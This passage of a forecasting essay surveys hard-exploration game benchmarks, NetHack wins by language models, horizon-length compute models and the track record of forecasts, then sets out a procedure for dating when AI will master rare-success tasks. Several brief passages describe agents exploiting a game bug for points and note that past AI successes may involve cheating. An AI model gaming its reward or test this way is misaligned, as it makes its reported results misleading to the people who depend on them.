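| January 2019 | Go-Explore without game knowledge | 43,763 | 1.2 billion to explore, then 4.4 billion to train a policy |
| January 2019 | Go-Explore with game knowledge | 666,474 | 173 million to clear three levels, then 4.6 billion to train a policy |
| March 2020 | Agent57 | 9,352 | Up to 90 billion |

The deep Q-network was the first algorithm to reach human level on many Atari games. It explored mostly by taking occasional random actions, which rarely got it past the traps in Montezuma's Revenge.

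Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, gave their agent a bonus for reaching unfamiliar screens. The same exact screen rarely appears twice, so they couldn't simply count visits. They used a model that estimates how probable each screen is. The less its estimate rises after one more sighting, the more familiar the screen must already be. The researchers converted this change into an equivalent number of visits, N. If the estimate rises from 1% to 1.1%, for example, N is about 10. The bonus was:

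bonus = 0.05 / √(N + 0.01)

The agent earns 0.5 for reaching a new screen and 0.005 for reaching one it has visited 100 times before. Within 50 million frames, it was consistently getting through 15 of the first level's 24 rooms. Several other groups matched this result over the next two years, but Burda and colleagues found none that had beaten it without demonstrations or access to the game's internal state.

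Random network distillation measures novelty with a prediction error instead of a count. One neural network, with random settings that never change, turns each screen into a list of numbers. A second network learns to predict those numbers. Its predictions are worst on screens unlike any the agent has seen, so the error can serve as a bonus.

Some earlier methods gave the agent a bonus when it failed to predict what would happen next, which rewarded it for seeking out randomness. When Burda and colleagues tested such a bonus, the agent moved back and forth between two rooms because it couldn't predict which one it would end up in, and it averaged only 400 points.

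With random network distillation, one run visited all 24 rooms and cleared the first level once. Agents rarely cleared it because the last room is behind two locked doors, and the level has six doors but only four single-use keys. Opening the doors nearest the start earns points immediately, so the agent has to give up early rewards to save two keys for the end.

Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues thought that curious agents also had trouble returning to promising places. An agent might explore half of one maze, switch to another and forget how to get back to where it stopped. It would get no bonus for retracing its route through the first maze, because that route is no longer new.

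Their method, which they describe in the 2019 paper *Go-Explore*, keeps a list of the places it has reached:

1. Shrink each screen to a grey image of 11 by 8 pixels, and treat screens that look the same at that size as one place.
2. Save the state of the game at each new place, along with the route there.
3. Choose a saved place, preferring those that seem promising, and reload the game there.
4. Take up to 100 random actions, add any new places to the list and repeat.

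This phase uses no neural network. It solved the first level in 57 of 100 runs, after an average of about 11 hours on one machine with 22 processor cores. In 51 of those 57 runs, the best route exploited a bug that makes gems keep appearing, so the researchers removed those routes. They then used the remaining routes as demonstrations in Salimans and Chen's method. The resulting policies cleared the first level 99.8% of the time.

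Go-Explore did far better when the researchers gave it the agent's position, the room and level numbers, and where it had found its keys. One policy scored 18 million points, well above the human record. Every level after the third is nearly identical, so a policy that had learned the first three could keep clearing levels.

Some researchers objected to reloading saved games during training because an agent in the real world usually can't do this. Ecoffet and colleagues replied that a trainer often has a simulator and needs only the final policy to cope with chance events. They later showed that a version of Go-Explore could learn to return to earlier places by playing instead of reloading, so training can include chance events throughout.

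Agent57 (Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) scored much less than Go-Explore on this game, but it was the first learning agent to beat the average human score on all 57 games in the Atari benchmark. Its 32 related policies ranged from ones that explored heavily to ones that pursued only points. The agent received bonuses for situations that were new in the current attempt and for situations that were new over its whole training. A controller learned which policies to use for each game and at each stage of training.

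Agent57 passed the human score on 51 games within five billion frames. The hard-exploration games Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall and Private Eye took longer. Skiing took the longest, at 78 billion frames, or about 41 years of continuous play.

Every run in Skiing gets a score, so success isn't rare in the same sense. However, the score arrives only at the end and depends on the time taken and the number of gates missed. Agent57 had to give much more weight to distant rewards, which made learning noisier. A task scored only at the end can therefore take a long time to learn even if every attempt earns some reward.

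### Pitfall

Pitfall has 255 rooms but only 32 treasures, and many actions lose a few points. An agent that explores without finding a treasure scores worse than one that does nothing. Early agents therefore learned to stand still or move back and forth near the start. GRPO would have the same problem, because when no attempt in a group found a treasure, the ones that explored most would often get the lowest advantages.

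Curiosity bonuses weren't enough to overcome this. The agent that Burda and colleagues trained with random network distillation, a curiosity bonus, beat the average human player on Montezuma's Revenge but averaged −3 on Pitfall, where it found no positive reward.

Go-Explore keeps exploring even when doing so loses points, but without knowledge of the game, its first version found only 22 rooms and no treasure. Ecoffet and colleagues suspected that the method treated different places as the same because many screens look almost identical. When they gave it the agent's position and the room number, it found all 255 rooms. The final policies averaged 59,494 points, and one attempt scored 107,363 out of a possible 112,000.

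Agents reached human level on Pitfall without this help in spring 2020. The average player scores 6,464. Agent57 averaged 18,756, though its results varied widely between runs. A new version of Go-Explore, which adjusted how it grouped screens as it explored, averaged 6,954. Agents took about 17 months longer to reach this standard on Pitfall than on Montezuma's Revenge.

The dispute about Pitfall concerns how researchers test agents. If the game always responds the same way, an agent can succeed by memorising a sequence of moves. To prevent this, many researchers make the game sometimes repeat the agent's previous action. Ecoffet and colleagues point out that Agent57 wasn't tested this way, and that some earlier algorithms had also scored points in Pitfall without the repeated actions. The new Go-Explore was the first algorithm to score above zero under the stricter test without human demonstrations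 or game knowledge.

### NetHack

In NetHack, a player has to fetch an amulet from the bottom of a dungeon, carry it back to the top and offer it to a god. Every game has a different dungeon, and death ends the game permanently. A winning game can take hundreds of thousands of steps.

NetHack became an AI benchmark in 2020 with the release of the NetHack Learning Environment. In a competition the following year, hand-written bots beat learned agents by a wide margin, but none came close to winning the game. *Beating the frontier on NetHack* (Ryan, Khan and Wilson, 2026) counts two earlier wins by bots on an older version of the game. One bot won in 2019 by predicting the game's random numbers.

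Language models also did poorly at first. When Paglieri and colleagues (2025) tested them on six kinds of game for the benchmark *BALROG*, the models had some success with the easier games but struggled with the harder ones. The benchmark gives partial credit for NetHack because wins were so rare. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026) explains that the benchmark uses records of human games to turn the dungeon level and experience level an agent reached into a probability of eventually winning, with a win counted as 100%.

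GPT-6 Astra won NetHack on 21 September 2026, which Kenny believes was the first win by a language model (*An LLM Beat NetHack*, 2026). In January, Kenny watched other models struggle and thought they would need a person to design a detailed interface for them. Astra instead wrote its own supporting software, nearly won on its first attempt and won on its third.

Astra had game-specific help when it won, since it could look things up during the game, including in NetHack's source code. Its one win in three attempts is consistent with a success rate anywhere from about 1% to more than 80%. Ryan and colleagues describe earlier wins by bots and AI, including Astra's, as narrow and dependent on lucky dungeons and characters suited to beginners.

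In November, they reported a more consistent result from Antithesis, the software-testing company where they work. The company says its product, a search tool guided by AI agents, found a winning path within five minutes in nearly 80% of dungeons. A winning path for one dungeon may not work in another, so this is closer to the first phase of Go-Explore than to a policy that can win a new game.

### What the dates support

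The delay before agents earned their first reward poorly predicted how long they took to master a game. In Montezuma's Revenge, rewards were available from the start, but agents took five years from the benchmark's release to beat an average player. In Pitfall, agents that met the stricter test and had no demonstrations earned no points for almost six years. The paper that reported their first points also reported human-level performance.

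The first time an agent completed something substantial, such as a level of Montezuma's Revenge, is a better comparison for a pass-or-fail project. Getting the first key in that game is more like passing one test out of hundreds. Random network distillation occasionally cleared the first level in October 2018, and Go-Explore cleared it almost every time three months later. In NetHack, a language model first won less than two months before the Antithesis result. In both games, a different method brought reliability, so the earlier policy might not have improved as quickly with more practice.

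Progress was usually sudden. The average score on Montezuma's Revenge roughly doubled between June 2016 and October 2018, then rose more than fivefold in three months. In late 2018, anyone extrapolating from past Pitfall scores would have predicted no progress.

Language models have also improved suddenly at some games. Chen (2026), in *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?*, reports that leading models could barely beat this card game a few months earlier, but had since come to win more than 90% of games at the easiest setting and up to 20% at the hardest.

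More computation helped, but was rarely enough without a new idea. Ecoffet and colleagues note that algorithms without curiosity bonuses scored 2,500 or less on Montezuma's Revenge, even with up to 22 billion frames of training. Burda and colleagues' largest run used ten times as many frames as a smaller one, but its average score was only a third higher (10,070 compared with 7,570).

Curiosity bonuses got agents through most of the first level of Montezuma's Revenge, and saved states let them finish it reliably. On Pitfall, Go-Explore went from scoring no points to expert level when it was given two facts about the agent's location. In NetHack, the language model had knowledge from its earlier training and could consult the source code.

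Once a method worked, researchers found ways to reduce the training it needed. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) describes a successor to Agent57 that cut the experience needed to reach human level 200-fold. On the game Alien, Agent57 scored about 3,100 after a billion frames, less than half the average human score. Its successor scored about 41,000 with a fifth as many frames. A first success that takes too much training to repeat may therefore become practical to repeat within a few years.

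### Why a long project could be harder than a game

Game researchers could run a very large number of attempts. Agent57 played for at most 30 minutes at a time, so its 78 billion frames represent at least 720,000 attempts. At the $100 per attempt assumed earlier for a long software project, that many attempts would cost at least $72 million. Many games can also run much faster than normal speed, whereas an agent working on a project may have to wait for programs to run or experiments to finish.

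Go-Explore also reloaded saved games instead of replaying the journey back to each place, which reduced the number of steps it had to simulate by at least a factor of ten. Software projects can allow saving and reloading too, but most laboratory experiments can't.

Even when saved states are available, they can produce solutions that work only once. Ecoffet and colleagues imagine an agent that can either cross a busy road or take a much longer route over a bridge. If it can keep returning to the same moment in the same traffic, it will eventually find a way to run between the cars. No policy could do that safely in new traffic. Similarly, an agent that repeatedly reloads a software project might find a version that passes only because a slow server happened to respond in time.

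Games also have clearer goals than many research projects. An agent has either cleared a level or it hasn't, although the gem bug shows that even an exact score can reward the wrong thing. An agent working on an open research question may not know whether it has succeeded.

### Why a language model could learn faster

The Atari agents had to discover by trial and error that ladders are for climbing and keys open doors, whereas language models learn this in pre-training. This difference is a major reason not to apply the Atari delays directly to current models.

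Kenny observes, though, that a model can explain a danger in NetHack well and then fail to act on what it knows. Models can also lose a lot of time after a setback. In a 141-hour Minecraft test, GPT-6 Astra got further than any other AI system but spent several hours farming potatoes after an explosion, according to Tom's Hardware's *'Defeated' GPT-6 Astra model spent several hours just farming potatoes*.

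NetHack is a favorable test of how much prior knowledge helps, because players have written so much about it. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark launched in March 2026, uses unfamiliar games and gives the agent neither the rules nor the goal. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September at a cost of $26,000, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. By December, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100% with a special test set-up, as Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026*.

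Models can therefore work out some new games without having read about them, which weakens the argument that a language model will be as helpless as an early Atari agent whenever a task is new. The result is less informative about projects that last for days, where an agent may have to keep track of thousands of decisions.

### How much a few games can support

After becoming benchmarks, the five tasks took about four to seven years to reach a human-level score, a first win by a language model or, for Minecraft, a diamond without human help. This range is a weak basis for a forecast. Researchers paid attention to these games because ordinary methods failed on them, and most of the 57 Atari games were much easier. Using only the famous cases would therefore overestimate how long games usually take to solve.

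Other features of the sample could make a forecast too optimistic. People can win all of these games, so researchers knew that solutions existed, and they worked hard to find them because the games were well-known benchmarks. A company's unusual software project may attract less effort, and an open research question may have no answer of the expected kind.

The five tasks are also not five independent cases, because the three Atari games belong to the same benchmark and the same two methods reached human level on all of them without game-specific help in spring 2020. If the five tasks count as three independent cases, all of which reached the chosen standard within seven years, the true share of similar tasks that would do so could still be as low as 37% at 95% confidence. With five independent cases, that lower bound would still be only 55%.

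A delay of several years is therefore a reasonable slow scenario if models make no useful progress on a task and trainers need a new method. It is a poor default if newer models already make partial progress, because language models went from struggling to winning within months at both NetHack and Slay the Spire.

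## Turning the judgements into a dated forecast

To estimate when AI will learn a task, a forecaster has to combine the success rate, the cost of attempts, the available remedies and the likely amount of transfer. People have tried to date AI's progress on long tasks since at least 2020, and their mistakes help show which of these factors matter most.

### Effective horizon length

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated how much computing it would take to train an AI that could speed up economic growth tenfold. Her biggest source of uncertainty was the effective horizon length, which Epoch AI describes as the amount of data it takes to tell whether a change to an AI system made it better or worse. Cotra measured it in seconds of the model's own activity. It might be about a second for predicting text and years for running a company. She used this formula:

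training computation = F × H × (K × P^α)

F is the computation the model uses per second, H is the effective horizon in seconds and P is the number of parameters. The term in brackets is the number of horizons of experience the model needs. Cotra's example is a model that can learn an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person. She assumed three billion parameters, 10^11 operations per second and a horizon of one hour. With K = 1,700 and α = 0.8, the model needs about 65 billion hours of experience. That comes to about 2 × 10^25 operations, which she priced at $200 million.

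The cost rises in proportion to the horizon. The same model would cost about $60,000 to train with a one-second horizon and more than $8 billion with a 40-hour horizon. For the economy-changing AI, Cotra's median estimates ranged from 10^31 operations if horizons were under 17 minutes to 10^38 if they were mostly months or years.

The formula doesn't include the success rate, so a task where attempts almost never succeed could need even more training. However, Cotra listed reasons why the effective horizon might be much shorter than the task. Demonstrations and human feedback could reward good early steps. Skills learned on short tasks might also carry over to longer ones, as the rules of arithmetic carry over to larger numbers. For example, a game of Dota 2 takes about 20 minutes, but OpenAI's agent learned to play it well with a horizon of about two minutes.

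Cotra showed how much this could matter by dividing skills into timescales, each ten times as long as the one before, from a second to about 32 years. The average horizon is 15 minutes if each timescale takes 80% of the remaining practice, but 4.4 years if each takes 20%. She at first leaned towards the view that long practice would account for most of the training compute, but ended up very unsure.

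### How models reached long tasks

The evidence since then suggests that what models learn on shorter tasks transfers to longer ones. By the MirrorCode arithmetic, training on 19-day attempts would take years, yet models that could do weeks of human work arrived within months of each other. Developers must therefore have relied largely on shorter tasks for training. Greenblatt also thought, in his April 2026 essay for Redwood Research, that training generally couldn't use as many resources per attempt as the finished model does, but that transfer from smaller tasks might not be hard.

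For software, part of the reason may be that long projects divide into short tasks, as the commenter on Greenblatt's essay argued. In Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*, Cotra adds that projects become easier to divide as they get longer. Several people can share a month's work more usefully than they can share the debugging of one failing test. She doubts that dividing projects will work completely, because splitting a six-month project cleanly enough might take two months.

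The 2020 report still put its central date for human-level AI in the 2050s. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, the main error was in how fast better algorithms reduce the compute needed for training. Cotra assumed gains of about 30% a year, and the actual figure was about 200%. The choice of horizon barely changed the overall date because the long and short estimates roughly cancelled out. A forecast for a single task has only one horizon, so nothing cancels out. A task that depends on a slow laboratory result can still need as much compute as the formula implies if no shorter task teaches the same skill.

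### How recent forecasts did

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions about AI progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected in six months usually took six to 18 months.

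| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% success | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Solving a famous open mathematics problem | About 2054 (median of a survey of AI researchers) | September 2026 |

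Todd gives two reasons for his errors. He was unsure whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also treated percentage points as equal steps, although a rise from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. The second mistake is especially easy to make when success is rare, because a rise from 0.1% to 1% is almost invisible on a chart but cuts the expected number of attempts needed for a first success by 90%.

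Forecasters don't always underestimate AI progress. Epoch AI found that the median forecasts for 2025 were mostly close. For example, forecasters expected a score of 40% on FrontierMath, and the result was 40.7%. Their largest error was on a cybersecurity benchmark, where they underestimated progress by 20 percentage points. They were most accurate when models' scores were already rising. The largest error in Todd's review was on open mathematics problems, where there had been no successes to extrapolate from.

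Cotra said on 5 March that her January forecast of a 24-hour METR time horizon by the end of 2026 was already much too low. Her new guess was more than 100 hours. Recent models have horizons of about a working week, well below her new guess, so she may have raised it too much.

Greenblatt's forecasts have moved in both directions. He had thought an eight-hour horizon by August 2025 was possible, but noted in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) that progress that year had been only somewhat faster than before. The next few models beat his expectations. In April 2026 he predicted that by the end of the year, AI would have a 50% horizon of years to decades on software that is easy to check and needs few new ideas. He expected the 90% horizon to be much shorter, more like hours or days.

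The first part of that prediction is still unproven. No model had completely rebuilt a large program in the MirrorCode results, though newer models may have come closer. The second part looks right, because horizons at higher success rates remain much shorter. METR's 80% horizon didn't reach three hours until April, after its 50% horizon had reached about 12 hours.

### When zero success ends abruptly

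The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a sudden rise in models' success at breaking into the institute's hardest simulated company network without human help. The institute had tested earlier models on networks with a planted weakness, but this one had none. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, while two later models succeeded in every completed run.

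Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the figures:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The institute spent five months building the network and expected it to last much longer as a test than it did. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 attempts, which puts its success rate above about 76% with 95% confidence. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate is less certain. If it had failed ten out of ten attempts, for example, that would be consistent with a rate as high as 26%. The success rate rose a lot between the two models, but the earlier rate may have been higher than one in a thousand.

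The conditions also made the task easier than a real attack. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the institute had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, no security team was watching, and a set-up error gave the model a head start. These conditions limit what we can infer from the result about real companies. They matter less for comparing models, provided that GPT-5.6 Sol faced the same ones.

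Other cyber tests show that a success rate can also stay at zero. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra on security challenges at four levels. The success rate rose from 14% to 63% on easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved a challenge at the top level, Elite. A forecaster who knew only that the newer model was much better at easier challenges couldn't have predicted which of these two zero success rates would rise.

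### Shorter horizons on real work

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that forecasts based on benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do at work. He compared them with data that OpenAI and Google published about their own use of AI. For the same models at 80% success, the horizons implied by benchmarks were 33 times as long as those inside OpenAI and 41 times those inside Google.

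For the best models on 1 September, he estimated a benchmark horizon of 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's internal figure of about 12 minutes. He also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. His explanation is that benchmark designers need tasks that a program can mark, so they leave out much of the messiness of real work.

Naam records three objections. One is that he used the wrong measure, because he took his benchmark horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, and not directly from METR's tests. This could explain part of the gap, but Todd thought in October that METR's 80% horizon was on track for about six hours by the end of the year, which is still 30 times as long as 12 minutes.

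Another objection is that Anthropic may be so far ahead of OpenAI and Google that data from those two companies would understate what the best models can do. Naam replies partly by criticising Anthropic for not publishing comparable data. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's finding that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. But that finding relies on the same benchmark index, so it can't show whether Anthropic's models are also ahead on everyday work.

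The third objection is that some workplace tasks are impossible, perhaps because the instructions are wrong or the agent lacks access to a file. If 15% of tasks are impossible, an agent has to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. If more than 20% are impossible, no agent can reach 80% at any task length. Impossible tasks could make the 80% horizon very short even for an agent that is good at long tasks.

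An 80% horizon also uses the wrong threshold for tasks that rarely succeed. It helps an employer decide what to delegate, but trainers can start with tasks that succeed 2–3% of the time. OpenAI's unaided success rate on tasks of two to four hours doubled from 23% to 46% between March and October, which nearly triples the odds of success. If each doubling of task length halves the odds, as in the earlier illustration, this implies a horizon doubling time of a little under five months, somewhat longer than METR's 3.6 months.

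Naam's figures are a good reason to choose a later date than benchmarks alone suggest, particularly when the forecast is for reliable work on unclear requests. They are less relevant to a port with a complete set of tests, which is closer to a benchmark than to most office work.

### A forecasting procedure

The forecaster first has to decide what counts as success, how much each attempt may cost and how much help people may give. In the examples below, the forecast is for the month when a leading model succeeds in at least half of its unaided attempts, which may be long after the first success.

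1. Bound the success rate. Run trial attempts with the best available model, read the failures and calculate the highest and lowest success rates consistent with the results.

2. Price the attempts. Work out the cost and the waiting time for a first success and for a group that training can use. It also helps to know what developers will pay. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that top AI researchers run up bills of as much as $23,000 a day for coding agents, which would buy 230 attempts at $100 each.

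3. Score the three remedies. Give subgoals, partial-credit graders and demonstrations 2 points each if they have worked on easier tasks of the same kind, 1 if they exist but are untested or incomplete, and 0 if nobody has them.

4. Estimate transfer from the last two model generations. Test both on the task itself, or on easier versions if both always fail, and compare the odds of success, p / (1 − p). If the newer model's odds are m times the older model's, then:

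   generations needed = ln(target odds / current odds) / ln(m)

On Irregular's challenges, m was about 10 at the easy level, 2.4 at medium and 3.1 at hard, so it is safer to use the hardest level that still has some successes.

5. Choose a reference class. If newer models are making progress, use the recent trend, which usually gives a wait of months or a few years. If they aren't, use the hard-exploration games, which took about four to seven years. Most tasks need some weight on both. As a rough rule, with no data behind it, a remedy score of 5 or 6 might justify 5% on the slow class and a score of 2 might justify 35%.

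6. State a median and a range. An 80% range should have a 10% chance of being too late and a 10% chance of being too early. Write down which assumption would have to fail for the result to fall outside it.

### Three worked forecasts

The inputs in this table are invented to show how the procedure works, so the dates are not predictions about real projects. All three forecasts start in December 2026 and assume a new model generation every four months.

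| | Large port with tests | New training method | Drug mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as success | The new program passes every hidden test | The method matches a human one that the model hasn't seen | A second laboratory confirms the explanation |
| Trial results | 4 of 20 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 5 |
| Success rate at 95% confidence | 6–44% | Below 22% | Below 45% |
| Price and length of an attempt | $1,000, two days | $5,000, four days | $200,000, six months |
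| Remedy score | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Last two generations | 40% to 70% on smaller ports | 5% to 12.5% on simpler methods | 7% to 10% of experiments complete a stage |
| Median | April 2027 | September 2029 | Early 2030 |
| 80% range | January 2027 to early 2028 | Mid-2028 to early 2033 | Mid-2028 to 2034 |

Attempts at the large port succeed often enough that a trainer could start at once. At a 20% success rate, 14 attempts would cost $14,000 and give a 95% chance of at least one success. On the smaller ports, the newer model's odds of success were 3.5 times the older model's. The odds on the large port have to rise fourfold for the success rate to reach 50%. At the same rate of improvement, that would take about 1.1 model generations, or between four and five months.

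The range starts early because the true success rate may already be above 40%. It ends late because the true rate may be near 6% and there may be less transfer to large programs than to small ones. A remedy score of 6 gives the slow class too little weight to move the median much.

The training method is harder to date because nobody has seen a success. Twelve failures rule out only a success rate above 22%, so the forecaster has to guess the current rate. A forecaster might guess one in 1,000, with one in 100 as the optimistic case and one in 10,000 as the pessimistic case. On simpler methods, the newer model's odds of success were about 2.7 times the older model's. If the odds grew at that pace, a model would reach a 50% success rate in about 28 months under the central guess, 18 under the optimistic one and 37 under the pessimistic one.

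These figures apply only if the trend continues, which the forecaster gives a 65% chance. The slow class gets the other 35% and adds no probability in the first four years, so the combined median falls when the trend's own cumulative probability reaches 77% (0.65 × 0.77 is about 0.5). If the optimistic and pessimistic cases mark the middle 80% of the trend's outcomes, reaching 77% takes about 33 months, which puts the combined median in September 2029.

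Two outside forecasts provide a check on this one. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which is 18 months after it announced that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern. If that target slips as much as the company leaders' six-month predictions in Todd's review, the researcher would arrive between March 2028 and March 2031. Greenblatt's median forecast for when AI will contribute more to AI research than all the human researchers was early 2031, though that is a broader achievement than inventing one method.

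A first success could come well before 2029. If the success rate is one in 1,000, a developer could spend about $15 million today and have a 95% chance of at least one success. If none came, the forecaster would have good reason to switch to the pessimistic guess.

The drug project depends much more on the laboratory. Suppose the explanation has five stages and a six-month project has time for 13 rounds of experiments. If 10% of rounds complete a stage, about one project in 150 will finish all five. The success rate reaches 50% when 35% of rounds complete a stage.

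In the example, the newer model raised this share from 7% to 10%, which multiplied the odds by about 1.5. At that rate, reaching 35% would take about four more generations, or 16 months. The project would then take six months, and a second laboratory would take another six to confirm the result, so the forecast date is April 2029.

That date is probably too early. If each model had proposed 200 experiments, the difference between 7% and 10% could easily be due to chance. Completing the stages may also produce an explanation that is true but has little to do with the drug's benefit. Allowing for slower progress and giving the slow class a 35% probability moves the median to early 2030. Training directly on whole projects wouldn't help much, because even ten updates would take five years.

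### Observations that should move the forecast

A forecaster should repeat the trial attempts whenever a new generation of models comes out, and sooner if one of these things happens.

| Observation | Change to the forecast |
|---|---|
| A first unaided success | Repeat the test, then move the date earlier if the success holds up. One success in 20 attempts is consistent with a rate anywhere from about 0.1% to 25%. |
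| A lower cost per attempt | Recalculate the budget. The fall from $429 to $168 on the UK institute's network would buy about two and a half times as many attempts. |
| A grader whose scores predict true success on new attempts | Raise the remedy score and put less weight on the slow class. |
| A faster laboratory test that agrees with the slow one | Shorten the waiting time and reconsider whether direct training is practical. |
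| Two generations that improve on easier versions but still never succeed at the task | Move the date later, since transfer may not be reaching the hardest step. |
| A published solution | Move the date earlier for repeating the result, but not for inventing something comparable. |
| Hidden human help or cheating in past successes | Remove those successes and estimate the success rate again. |
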